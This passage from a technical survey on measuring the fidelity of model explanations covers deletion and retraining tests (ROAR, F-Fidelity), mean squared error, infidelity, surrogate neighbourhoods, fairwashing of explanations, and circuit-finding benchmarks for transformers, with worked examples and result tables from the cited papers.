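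Song, Cha and Seo (2023) take this criticism further in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. If the label equals x1 but a model relies on x2, a faithful explainer marks x2, and the retrained model can still predict the label from x1 after x2 is removed. An explainer that always marks x1, regardless of the model, gets a better ROAR score.

Similarly, on a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, deleting a random half of the pixels and retraining left an accuracy of 71%. Deleting a single random rectangle of the same area left 28%. Neither deletion depended on the model. The accuracies differed because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than one large hole.

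Song and colleagues then tried blurring the explainers' heatmaps, which can't add information about the model. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three amounts of deletion. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, but their consistency indicates that ROAR and ROAD give smooth heatmaps better scores partly because they are smooth.

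Applied to single deletion, retraining would also be expensive, because it would require a new model for each feature.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) seek a compromise in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen features deleted, up to 10% by default. The deletions don't depend on any explanation, so the same copy can be used for every explainer. This also avoids a leak in ROAR, where the retrained network can predict the class from the shape of the deleted area.

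To score an explanation, they delete a random half of its top-ranked features and record whether the copy still predicts the correct class. They never delete more than 10% of the input, so the altered inputs resemble those in the extra training. They average the results of 50 random draws for each input and repeat the test with the lowest-ranked features.

The extra training made a large difference to image networks. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, blanking 5% of the input lowered the original ResNet's accuracy from 73% to 57%, and blanking 10% lowered it to 42%. The fine-tuned copy's accuracy stayed at 73% throughout.

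To check the resulting scores, Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known order of quality by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of an established explainer's heatmap with random noise. The version with no noise should rank first and the fully random one last. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the order each test produced when it deleted the most important features. The signs are reversed from the original, so 1 means perfect recovery and −1 means the exact opposite order.

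| Dataset and explainer | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other tests in every row, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the five. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also deletes a random part of the top features, but it has no fine-tuning and no 10% limit. Most of the improvement over ordinary deletion in those three rows therefore came from deleting fewer features, chosen at random, rather than from fine-tuning.

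The negative numbers mean that a test ranked the noisier explanations above the originals. For ordinary deletion, this is probably because noise scatters the deleted pixels across the image, which may disrupt the network's output more than one compact gap. ROAR's results are harder to explain, since its bias towards smooth heatmaps should have favoured the originals. Zheng and colleagues suggest information leakage and problems with retraining as possible causes.

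All four tests recovered the order perfectly in these five cases when they deleted the least important features. On sensor readings from a boiler, where deleting the least important features was the harder version, F-Fidelity scored 0.86 and the others between 0.22 and 0.53. For text, ordinary deletion did about as well as F-Fidelity. One text model's accuracy fell only from 82% to 80% when 10% of the words were blanked, so fine-tuning had little to repair. Zheng and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring this loss of accuracy before choosing a test.

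The experiment assumes that the original explainer was good, because noise can't make a useless heatmap worse. This may partly explain the weak GradCAM and LayerCAM results on CIFAR-100. The six versions also range from no noise to pure noise, so a test that can sort them may still fail to separate two reasonable explainers.

F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR. For two explainers on Tiny ImageNet it took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378, and each further explainer would add about 550 seconds instead of about 3,700. But it still doesn't test the original model, only a fine-tuned copy. Training with larger deletions made the copy more robust, but it also disagreed with the original more often. Fine-tuning lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 50% to 47%. Zheng and colleagues found that GradCAM heatmaps from an original model and its copy highlighted similar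 regions, which is reassuring, but this was only a visual check.

For single deletion, the extra training would only need to cover inputs with one missing feature. An image network may not need this training, because blanking one patch out of 196 is a mild change. In a table with five columns, however, one missing value is 20% of the input.

### Redundant features

Even a perfectly realistic deletion can miss an important feature if another feature keeps the output unchanged. This is why explanation B gets a perfect single-deletion score on the worked model, 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4), even though it marks both x3 and x4 as irrelevant.

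Deleting features two at a time reveals the error. For each of the ten pairs, the table shows the measured drop in output and the drops predicted by adding the two features' scores under A and under B.

| Deleted pair | Actual drop | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x1, x3 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| x1, x4 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| x1, x5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| x2, x4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
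| x2, x5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x3, x4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x3, x5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x4, x5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

These drops produce the pair correlations given earlier, 0.91 for A and 0.89 for B. A scores slightly higher even though it is wrong about six pairs, while B is wrong about one and exactly right about the other nine. This is because A's six errors are all the same size and in the same direction, so they reduce the correlation only a little, whereas B misses the pair x3 and x4 completely.

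No set of scores could match the change in output for every deletion. To match the single deletions, x3 and x4 must each score 0, but to match the deletion of both, their scores must add up to 3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* notes that no attribution method matches the changes in output exactly for feature sets of every size.

Features that work only in combination cause the opposite error. For example, f(x) = 2x1 + 3x2x3 outputs 5 at (1, 1, 1). Deleting x1 lowers the output by 2, and deleting either x2 or x3 lowers it by 3, because the product needs both. The three drops add up to 8, which is more than the output itself. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and their correlation with the single-deletion drops is −1. When the tester deletes pairs instead, the drops are 5, 5 and 3. Their correlation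 with the Shapley values summed over each pair is 1, while the correlation for occlusion falls from 1 with single deletions to −1 with pairs.

Redundancy also causes trouble for sequential deletion, which needs a single ranking that works at every stage. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be the best at every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. The best sets are always nested if the features' effects simply add up. Their argument is about sets of features that the tester keeps, but it applies equally to sets that the tester deletes. In the worked model, the most damaging pair to delete is x1 and x2 (damage 6), and the most damaging three are x1, x3 and x4 (damage 7). The three don't include x2, so no ranking is best at both sizes.

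### The cost of larger sets

Deleting features in pairs is enough for the worked model because only two of its features are redundant. If any one of three features were enough to produce the output, the output wouldn't change until all three were deleted. Hooker and colleagues saw the same limitation in ROAR and measured accuracy at several levels of deletion, hoping that a sudden drop would reveal a redundant group. Their result suggests that such groups can be large in photographs, since a random 10% of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy.

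The number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature, and a 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion possible pairs of pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore divides each image into segments and deletes random sets of segments. This leaves far fewer possible sets, so a sample of 100 should be more representative.

The size of the sets still matters. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches, so a random sample of 100 pairs has only about a 0.5% chance of including one particular redundant pair. A random set of 98 patches, half the image, has about a 25% chance of containing both patches in that pair. Large sets are therefore much more efficient for finding redundancy, but an image with half its patches missing looks very different from the training data.

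F-Fidelity limits deletions to 10% of the image, which keeps the inputs more realistic. But a random set of 19 patches has only about a 0.9% chance of containing both patches in the pair, so a sample of 100 sets would include them together about once.

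## Mean squared error between model and explanation

A deletion test that uses correlation gives explanation C a perfect mark even though its scores are ten times too large. Model-explanation MSE compares the model's output with the output that the explanation predicts, so it depends on both the size and the pattern of the scores.

### How an explanation makes a prediction

A surrogate is a small model, so it predicts the output directly. With an attribution, the tester needs a rule for turning scores into a predicted output, and the rule depends on what the scores mean. If they are contributions relative to a baseline, like Shapley values, the tester adds the scores of the features still present to the baseline output. If they are slopes, like the gradient, the tester multiplies each slope by the change in its feature and adds the results to the original output.

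Some attributions can't be used to make predictions as they are. Scaling a heatmap to sum to 1 removes the units that a prediction needs, and showing only magnitudes removes the signs. Mean squared error therefore suits LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients better than GradCAM.

Once the explanation can make predictions, its MSE is the average squared difference between those predictions and the model's outputs. The example model, 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4), has five features that can each be present or absent, which gives 32 possible inputs. When only x3 is absent, the model outputs 9 and A predicts 7.5, a squared error of 2.25. A makes this error on the half of the inputs where exactly one of x3 and x4 is present and no error on the rest, so its MSE is 1.125.

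| Explanation | MSE | MSE with the best added constant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| B | 6.75 | 1.6875 |
| C | 1,019.25 | 406.6875 |
| D | 9.125 | 8.5625 |
| Always predicting 5.25 | 6.6875 | 6.6875 |

The last row is for a constant prediction of the model's average output, 5.25. Its error is lower than B's, which is surprising because B has the correct scores for x1 and x2. But B leaves out the 3 that x3 and x4 contribute in three-quarters of the inputs, so its predictions are 2.25 too low on average. Adding 2.25 to each prediction cuts B's error to 1.6875, far below that of the constant prediction.

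Adding a constant also lowers A's error, to 0.5625, which is the lowest that any sum of five scores and a constant can reach on these inputs. D hardly improves, because its problem is the wrong features rather than the wrong level. C would also need rescaling, and becomes identical to the adjusted B if the tester divides its scores by ten and adds 2.25. Anyone publishing an MSE should therefore report any such adjustments, since they can affect the error more than the choice between two explainers does.

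### RMSE, R-squared and matching decisions

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it has the same units as the output. A's RMSE is 1.06, so its predictions are typically off by about 1 on a scale from 0 to 9. R-squared compares the MSE with the variance of the outputs, which is 6.6875 here. Nauta and colleagues also list versions that use the average absolute difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities.

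For classifiers, the usual measure is the share of matching decisions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) gives the formula for an explanation e, a model b and a set of inputs X as

fidelity(e) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[e(x) = b(x)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two decisions are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose that the worked model approves an application when its output is at least 5. The explanations, without any added constants, then score as follows.

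| Explanation | RMSE | R-squared | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 0.83 | 28 of 32 |
| B | 2.60 | −0.01 | 20 of 32 |
| C | 31.93 | −151.41 | 28 of 32 |
| D | 3.02 | −0.36 | 20 of 32 |
| Always predicting 5.25 | 2.59 | 0 | 20 of 32 |

C has by far the largest error but ties with A for the most matching decisions, because its predictions are far from the model's outputs but usually on the same side of the cut-off. B and D match the model's decisions no more often than approving everyone would, which gives 20 matches. The share of matching decisions means little without this baseline, especially when the model makes the same decision for nearly everyone.

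### Testing on new inputs

The error must be measured on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate. Suppose someone fits a linear formula to the worked model's original input and the five inputs with one feature missing. The formula has six adjustable numbers, five scores and a constant, so it can match any six outputs on these inputs exactly. The fitted formula has B's scores and a constant of 3, and its error on these six inputs is zero. Its MSE on the other 26 inputs is 2.77, because none of the six inputs used for fitting had both x3 and x4 missing.

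More flexible surrogates, such as large decision trees, can memorise many more inputs. To get new test inputs, the tester only needs to generate them and run the model, so there is little excuse for reporting the error on the training inputs.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, apply squared error to changes in the output instead of the output itself. If I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features and Φ is the list of scores, written as slopes, then

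infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product I·Φ multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output predicted from the scores. The second part is the actual drop, and E averages the squared difference between the two over the perturbations the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues developed the measure from Sensitivity-n by replacing the correlation with squared error and allowing perturbations other than setting features to a single baseline.

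At the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, deleting a feature lowers its value by 1, so the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted features' scores.

| Explanation | Infidelity, single deletions | Infidelity, all 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| B | 0 | 2.25 |
| C | 324 | 1,095.75 |
| D | 7.3 | 9.125 |

B still has the lowest error on single deletions, but C no longer ties with it. Over all 32 combinations, the errors of A and D are unchanged because each one's scores add up to the full output of 9, while B's error falls from 6.75 to 2.25. Measuring drops from the original output has the same effect as adding to each explanation the constant that makes it exact at the input it explains, which is 3 for B.

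The choice of perturbations largely determines which explainer has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion minimises infidelity when features are deleted one at a time, the gradient does so for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values do so under one particular weighting of random subsets. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline, any scores that add up to the total change in the model's output have zero infidelity. Both A and D meet this condition, though D credits a feature the model doesn't use.

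In the experiments with image networks, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from pictures. They constructed the explanation labelled "Square" in the table to minimise infidelity for exactly these perturbations.

| Explainer | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
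| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square was therefore expected to do best. Comparing the other methods is more useful. KernelSHAP did clearly better than the three gradient-based methods on the two datasets that included it. Infidelity can't be compared across columns because the networks' outputs vary by different amounts. A row for an explanation with every score at zero would have helped, since its infidelity is the average squared change in output. In the worked model, that explanation scores 20.75 over the 32 combinations.

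Averaging an explanation over many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, usually lowered infidelity. For plain gradients on the digits, infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84 in a test that moved each image towards a noisy baseline. Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing can help when the explanation changes much faster than the model does from one input to the next.

They then tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and 16 people used explanations to work out which. They were right 47% of the time with gradients (infidelity 0.55), 53% with Integrated Gradients (0.35) and 88% with an explanation optimised for low infidelity (0.00). Guessing would give 50%, so only the optimised explanation helped much. But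 its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, which closely matched the participants' task of working out which half the network used.

### The neighbourhood

A local explanation only needs to match the model near the input it explains. LIME allows for this by giving each input zk a weight π(zk), which multiplies the squared difference between the model's output f(zk) and the surrogate's prediction g(zk):

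weighted MSE = Σ π(zk) (f(zk) − g(zk))² / Σ π(zk)

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives LIME's weights as π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from z to the explained input and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only very close inputs count. LIME minimises the numerator of the fraction when it fits its formula, and dividing by the total weight turns the numerator into an average.

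In the worked model, the squared distance can be the number of missing features, so each missing feature multiplies an input's weight by the same fraction. With the best constant for each explanation and each weighting, the errors are:

| Weight multiplier per missing feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs equal) | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1/4 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

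Explanation A has a lower mean squared error than explanation B over a wide neighbourhood, but a higher one over a narrow neighbourhood. Near the original input, usually at most one of the redundant features is missing, so the output doesn't change, as B predicts. Further out, both are often missing, which favours A. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without the neighbourhood it was measured over.

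*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this problem, separates the neighbourhood used for testing from the one used for training. Its test draws inputs evenly from a sphere around the explained input and uses AUC to measure how well the surrogate reproduces the model's decisions there. AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

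On artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, LIME's fidelity was worse in small spheres than in large ones. Its boundaries for three points in different places had similar slopes, although the model's real boundary ran in a different direction near each point. LIME samples from the whole dataset and relies on weights to make the result local, which evidently wasn't enough here.

Local Surrogate, an alternative from Laugel and colleagues, searches outwards from the explained input for the nearest input that the model puts in the other class. It then trains on inputs around that point, where the model's decision changes. The table gives the average AUC in test spheres whose radius is 5% of the distance from the explained input to the furthest point in the data. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

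| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing LIME's kernel helped on the half-moons but made little difference on the real datasets, so where the training inputs came from mattered more than their weights. The test can't be used if the sphere is too small to reach the model's decision boundary, because all the inputs in it then belong to one class and the AUC is undefined.

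A very narrow kernel can also leave LIME with nothing to learn from. When Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest's prediction about a wine, it gave every feature a score of zero at σ = 0.1, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input. Their method, S-LIME, instead draws samples at distances that match σ. For a small neural network on Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, it raised the best average R-squared from 0.31 to 0.79.

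But even good sampling doesn't help if the model is flat near the input. A decision tree's output is constant over small regions, so an almost useless explanation that assigns zero to every feature can have zero error there. R-squared is undefined when the outputs don't vary, which at least makes this case detectable.

Changing the size of the neighbourhood can change an explanation's content as well as its accuracy. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple formulas to a neural network in spheres of different sizes around one point. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest sphere and negative in the smaller ones. They recommend looking at a range of radii instead of picking one, and they count covering a larger region as a merit in itself. That seems sensible, because otherwise a tester can always reduce the error by shrinking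 the region.

### Recent surrogates and their errors

Two recent studies used more flexible surrogates to try to lower the error. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) introduced HF-LIME, which fits connected straight segments whose slope can change at chosen values of a feature, and can also multiply features together. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear formula but draws its training inputs directly from a ball around the explained input. HF-LIME samples the same way as LEMON, so comparing LIME with LEMON mainly shows the effect of sampling, while comparing LEMON with HF-LIME mainly shows the effect of the more flexible formula.

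The experiments used five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, and tested each surrogate on 50,000 generated inputs. These are the average RMSEs for a neural network that classifies wines from 13 features and outputs probabilities.

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
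| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Across the study, LEMON's error averaged 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's averaged 32% below LEMON's. Both changes therefore helped on average, but HF-LIME's error wasn't always lower than LEMON's. With a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

At large widths, LIME's RMSE reached 0.811 on the wine data and 0.985 on the breast cancer data, while always predicting a probability of 0.5 can never give an RMSE above 0.5. Some of the best scores should also be compared with a constant prediction. For a naive Bayes model on the breast cancer data, LEMON and HF-LIME both had an RMSE of 0.001 at the default width, but 0.105 and 0.077 respectively at a width of 0.5. The most likely reason is that the model's output is almost constant across most of the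 larger region used at the default width, so a suitable constant would also have predicted it well.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) used R-squared, which takes the spread of the outputs into account. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers using three kinds of surrogate: a linear formula, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, and training turns its sharp yes-or-no splits into gradual ones. They fitted all the surrogates to perturbed copies of the explained input, giving more weight to closer copies.

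| Dataset | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

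The neural decision tree performed best on seven of the eight datasets, but the linear formula was clearly best for house prices in Ames, so no surrogate suits every model. It is also unclear from the score's definition whether the test inputs were separate from the training inputs, which matters more for a flexible tree than for a linear formula.

Flexible surrogates still have drawbacks. On the digits, the neural decision tree's importance scores had an average similarity of 0.816 between runs, where 1 means identical proportions, compared with 0.980 for the linear formula. A surrogate as complicated as the model would have no error but would explain nothing, so comparing errors is only fair between surrogates that a reader could understand about equally well.

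### Why matching outputs is not enough

Nauta and colleagues insist that this kind of measure does not evaluate correctness, because an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs through different reasoning. They support this with a mathematical result from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020).

Anders and colleagues' simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by

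0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient makes the discrimination obvious, because gender has nine times the weight of income. The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any score. The new formula is

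0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

It treats every real applicant exactly as before, but its gradient suggests that the decision is all about money.

The same arithmetic applies if the second formula is a surrogate for the first model. Its MSE on real applicants is zero, although it gives its largest weight to taxes, which the first model doesn't use.

The general theorem covers curved models and any explanation the manipulator wants. It assumes that real data, such as photographs, vary in far fewer independent ways than they have features. Training determines how the model responds to changes that occur in the data, but not how it responds to other changes. If the data have D features but vary in only d independent ways, the manipulator can build a model that gives the same outputs on the data as the original, but whose gradient differs from the desired one by an MSE of at most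 d/D, after suitable scaling. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 ways, the limit would be about 0.026.

Anders and colleagues retrained image networks so that their explanations showed the number 42, whatever the input image. The MSE between the original and retrained networks' output probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points. A single retrained network was enough to corrupt the explanations from the gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients methods.

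The same objection applies to the worked model. Suppose that x1 and x5 are equal in every test input. D attributes x1's effect to x5, but this no longer changes its predictions, so its MSE falls from 9.125 to 1.125. A's MSE is also 1.125, so the test no longer distinguishes a correct account of the features from one that includes an unused feature and omits the most important one.

The natural response is to test on inputs that break the correlation. On the 16 inputs where x1 and x5 differ, A's error is still 1.125, while D's is 17.125. The same kind of test reveals the bank's trick. Raising an applicant's income by one unit without changing the taxes raises the first formula's score by 0.1 and the second's by 400.1.

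*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) gives some evidence that explanations fitted to data with one set of correlations often do worse on data with another. The experiment trained neural networks on synthetic data with 2 to 10 features, fitted explanations to them, and measured fidelity on data with altered correlations. Averaged over 100 runs, fidelity dropped most for MUSE, a rule-based explainer, followed by LIME and SHAP. The fidelity of ROPE, which the same paper designed to withstand these shifts, fell by less than 10%.

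The reply largely works for claims about which features a model uses. If an explanation matches the model on every combination of features, it can't give weight to a feature that has no effect. Gaudel and colleagues found a related pattern on the Compas data, using a logistic regression whose features they knew. LIME had an R-squared of 0.42 and found 52% of those features, while S-LIME had an R-squared of 1.00 and found them all. For a decision tree on the same data, however, both methods had an R-squared of about 0.35 and found about two-thirds of the features, along with many wrong ones.

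Breaking correlations creates unrealistic inputs, and the model may behave on them in ways that never affect a real prediction. Anders and colleagues prefer to change the explanation, keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. This removes everything the manipulator was free to choose. In the loan example, both formulas then get weights of 0.90 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. This exposes the discrimination, but it also gives some credit to taxes in the first model, which ignores them. The corrected explanation describes how the model treats real applicants and no longer describes its formula. The correction also takes a lot of computation for complicated data. Finding the right directions for one set of small photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

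Even with realistic inputs, a low error rarely identifies a single explanation. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many local formulas, including those fitted to neighbouring inputs, can predict the same output almost equally well. They use this redundancy to replace hundreds of local explanations with as few as five that together still imitate the model closely. But it also means that someone who wants a particular explanation of a prediction may have several accurate formulas to choose from.

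A small error can also be concentrated in one group of people. If a surrogate agrees with a bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, the other 50 could all be women whom the model rejects and the surrogate accepts. The surrogate would then have 95% fidelity and look much fairer than the model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* studies deliberate attacks of this kind. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed through a user study with domain experts that misleading explanations can persuade people to trust a problematic model, and they warn that high fidelity does not prevent this. Reporting the error separately for each group would catch the simplest cases.

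### Faithful to the model, but not to the data

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs closely without performing the task as well as the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained neural networks to predict numbers, then fitted linear surrogates to the networks' outputs and, for comparison, ordinary linear models directly to the data.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R-squared of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the R-squared was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the ordinary linear model and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate could miss just 8% of the variation in the network's outputs and still lose the network's whole advantage over the linear model, because that advantage was only 0.09 and a small part of a model's behaviour can account for most of its value.

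That explains why the surrogate lost the network's advantage, but not why it did so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If the surrogate and the linear model were both exact best fits on the test data, most of the network's error would have to be a linear function of the features, and training would normally remove that kind of error. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, or from differences between the training and test data.

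The second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested it on the top and bottom 10%. The surrogate's R-squared with the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top group. In the middle group, the surrogate's RMSE on actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the top group, it was 0.086 lower, because the network predicted poorly for incomes outside its training range and the surrogate, a simpler formula, predicted less poorly. The R-squared between the two therefore didn't show that the network had become unreliable in the top group.

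MSE can still measure fidelity, because fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model, not the world. An accurate explanation of a bad model should reproduce its mistakes, so a high fidelity score is a poor reason to trust the model's predictions or to replace the network with its surrogate.

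## Fidelity of explanations of a language model's internals

Attributions and surrogates relate a model's output to its input. Researchers who study language models often want to explain the steps in between. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. The model's activations are the numbers these components compute for a given text.

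A circuit is a small set of components, together with the connections between them, that supposedly performs a particular task. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for making activations easier to read. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + z1d1 + z2d2 + …

Each d is a fixed direction, ideally with one recognisable meaning, such as positive sentiment. Each z is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current text, and most z values are zero. All three measures of fidelity also apply to these explanations, with components or autoencoder features in place of input features.

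### Transformers with a planted circuit

To check an explanation against a known answer, the tester has to build a transformer whose circuit is known in advance, much as others handcrafted networks to test ordinary attributions. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the program's steps are the circuit. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained one.

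In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow given programs. Suppose a program counts the letter "a" in a text and then doubles the count. During training, they replaced the counting component's activation with its value on another text, one with three a's. The network was penalized if it didn't then output 6, whatever the original text was. Components outside the circuit that implements the program could still affect the output, so they added a second penalty for when swapping one of those components' activations changed the answer.

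Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the collection's 86 small models, and all 16 passed both kinds of swap test on all the validation data. But setting components outside the planted circuits to zero still changed some outputs, so either the circuits are slightly incomplete or zero is a poor replacement value.

A circuit finder gives each connection a score. These scores are usually evaluated with AUROC (also called AUC), which here measures how reliably connections in the planted circuit score higher than the others. In the 2024 tests, the best finders were ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal matters, and a method that uses Integrated Gradients. The difference between them was not statistically significant.

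Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more finders on one planted circuit and on several ordinary language models. The planted circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Since nobody has the true circuit of an ordinary model, they measured how well each proposed circuit reproduced its behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

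Here m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated (its activation replaced). If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. They calculated faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1, so 0 is best. The table shows this average for GPT-2 on the same task.

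| Circuit finder | Planted circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: distance from full model |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching, which replaces the signal on one connection at a time and measures the effect, ranked first on GPT-2 but last on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Because it tests connections separately, it would also miss redundant ones, like x3 and x4 in the worked model. Neither reason fully explains why it scored so far below chance on the planted circuit. Random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

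Later work has mostly improved the behavioural score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods, several of which matched or beat the earlier ones on ordinary models. It reports no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the true circuit.

The newest planted-circuit results are much higher. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 25 transformers with known circuits and had it predict the circuits of 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A different method, fitted separately to each transformer, reached 0.950. Because the neural network learned from planted circuits, it may partly have learned what planting does to a transformer. The experiment included no ordinary models to test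 this.

*InterpBench* models are also tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a finder that fails on such simple models won't be faithful on large ones. But the gradients in their models were unusually small, perhaps because of the strict training, which may be why some gradient-based finders did badly. Those finders could do better on an ordinary model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes concerns that results from synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers.

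### Ablating components

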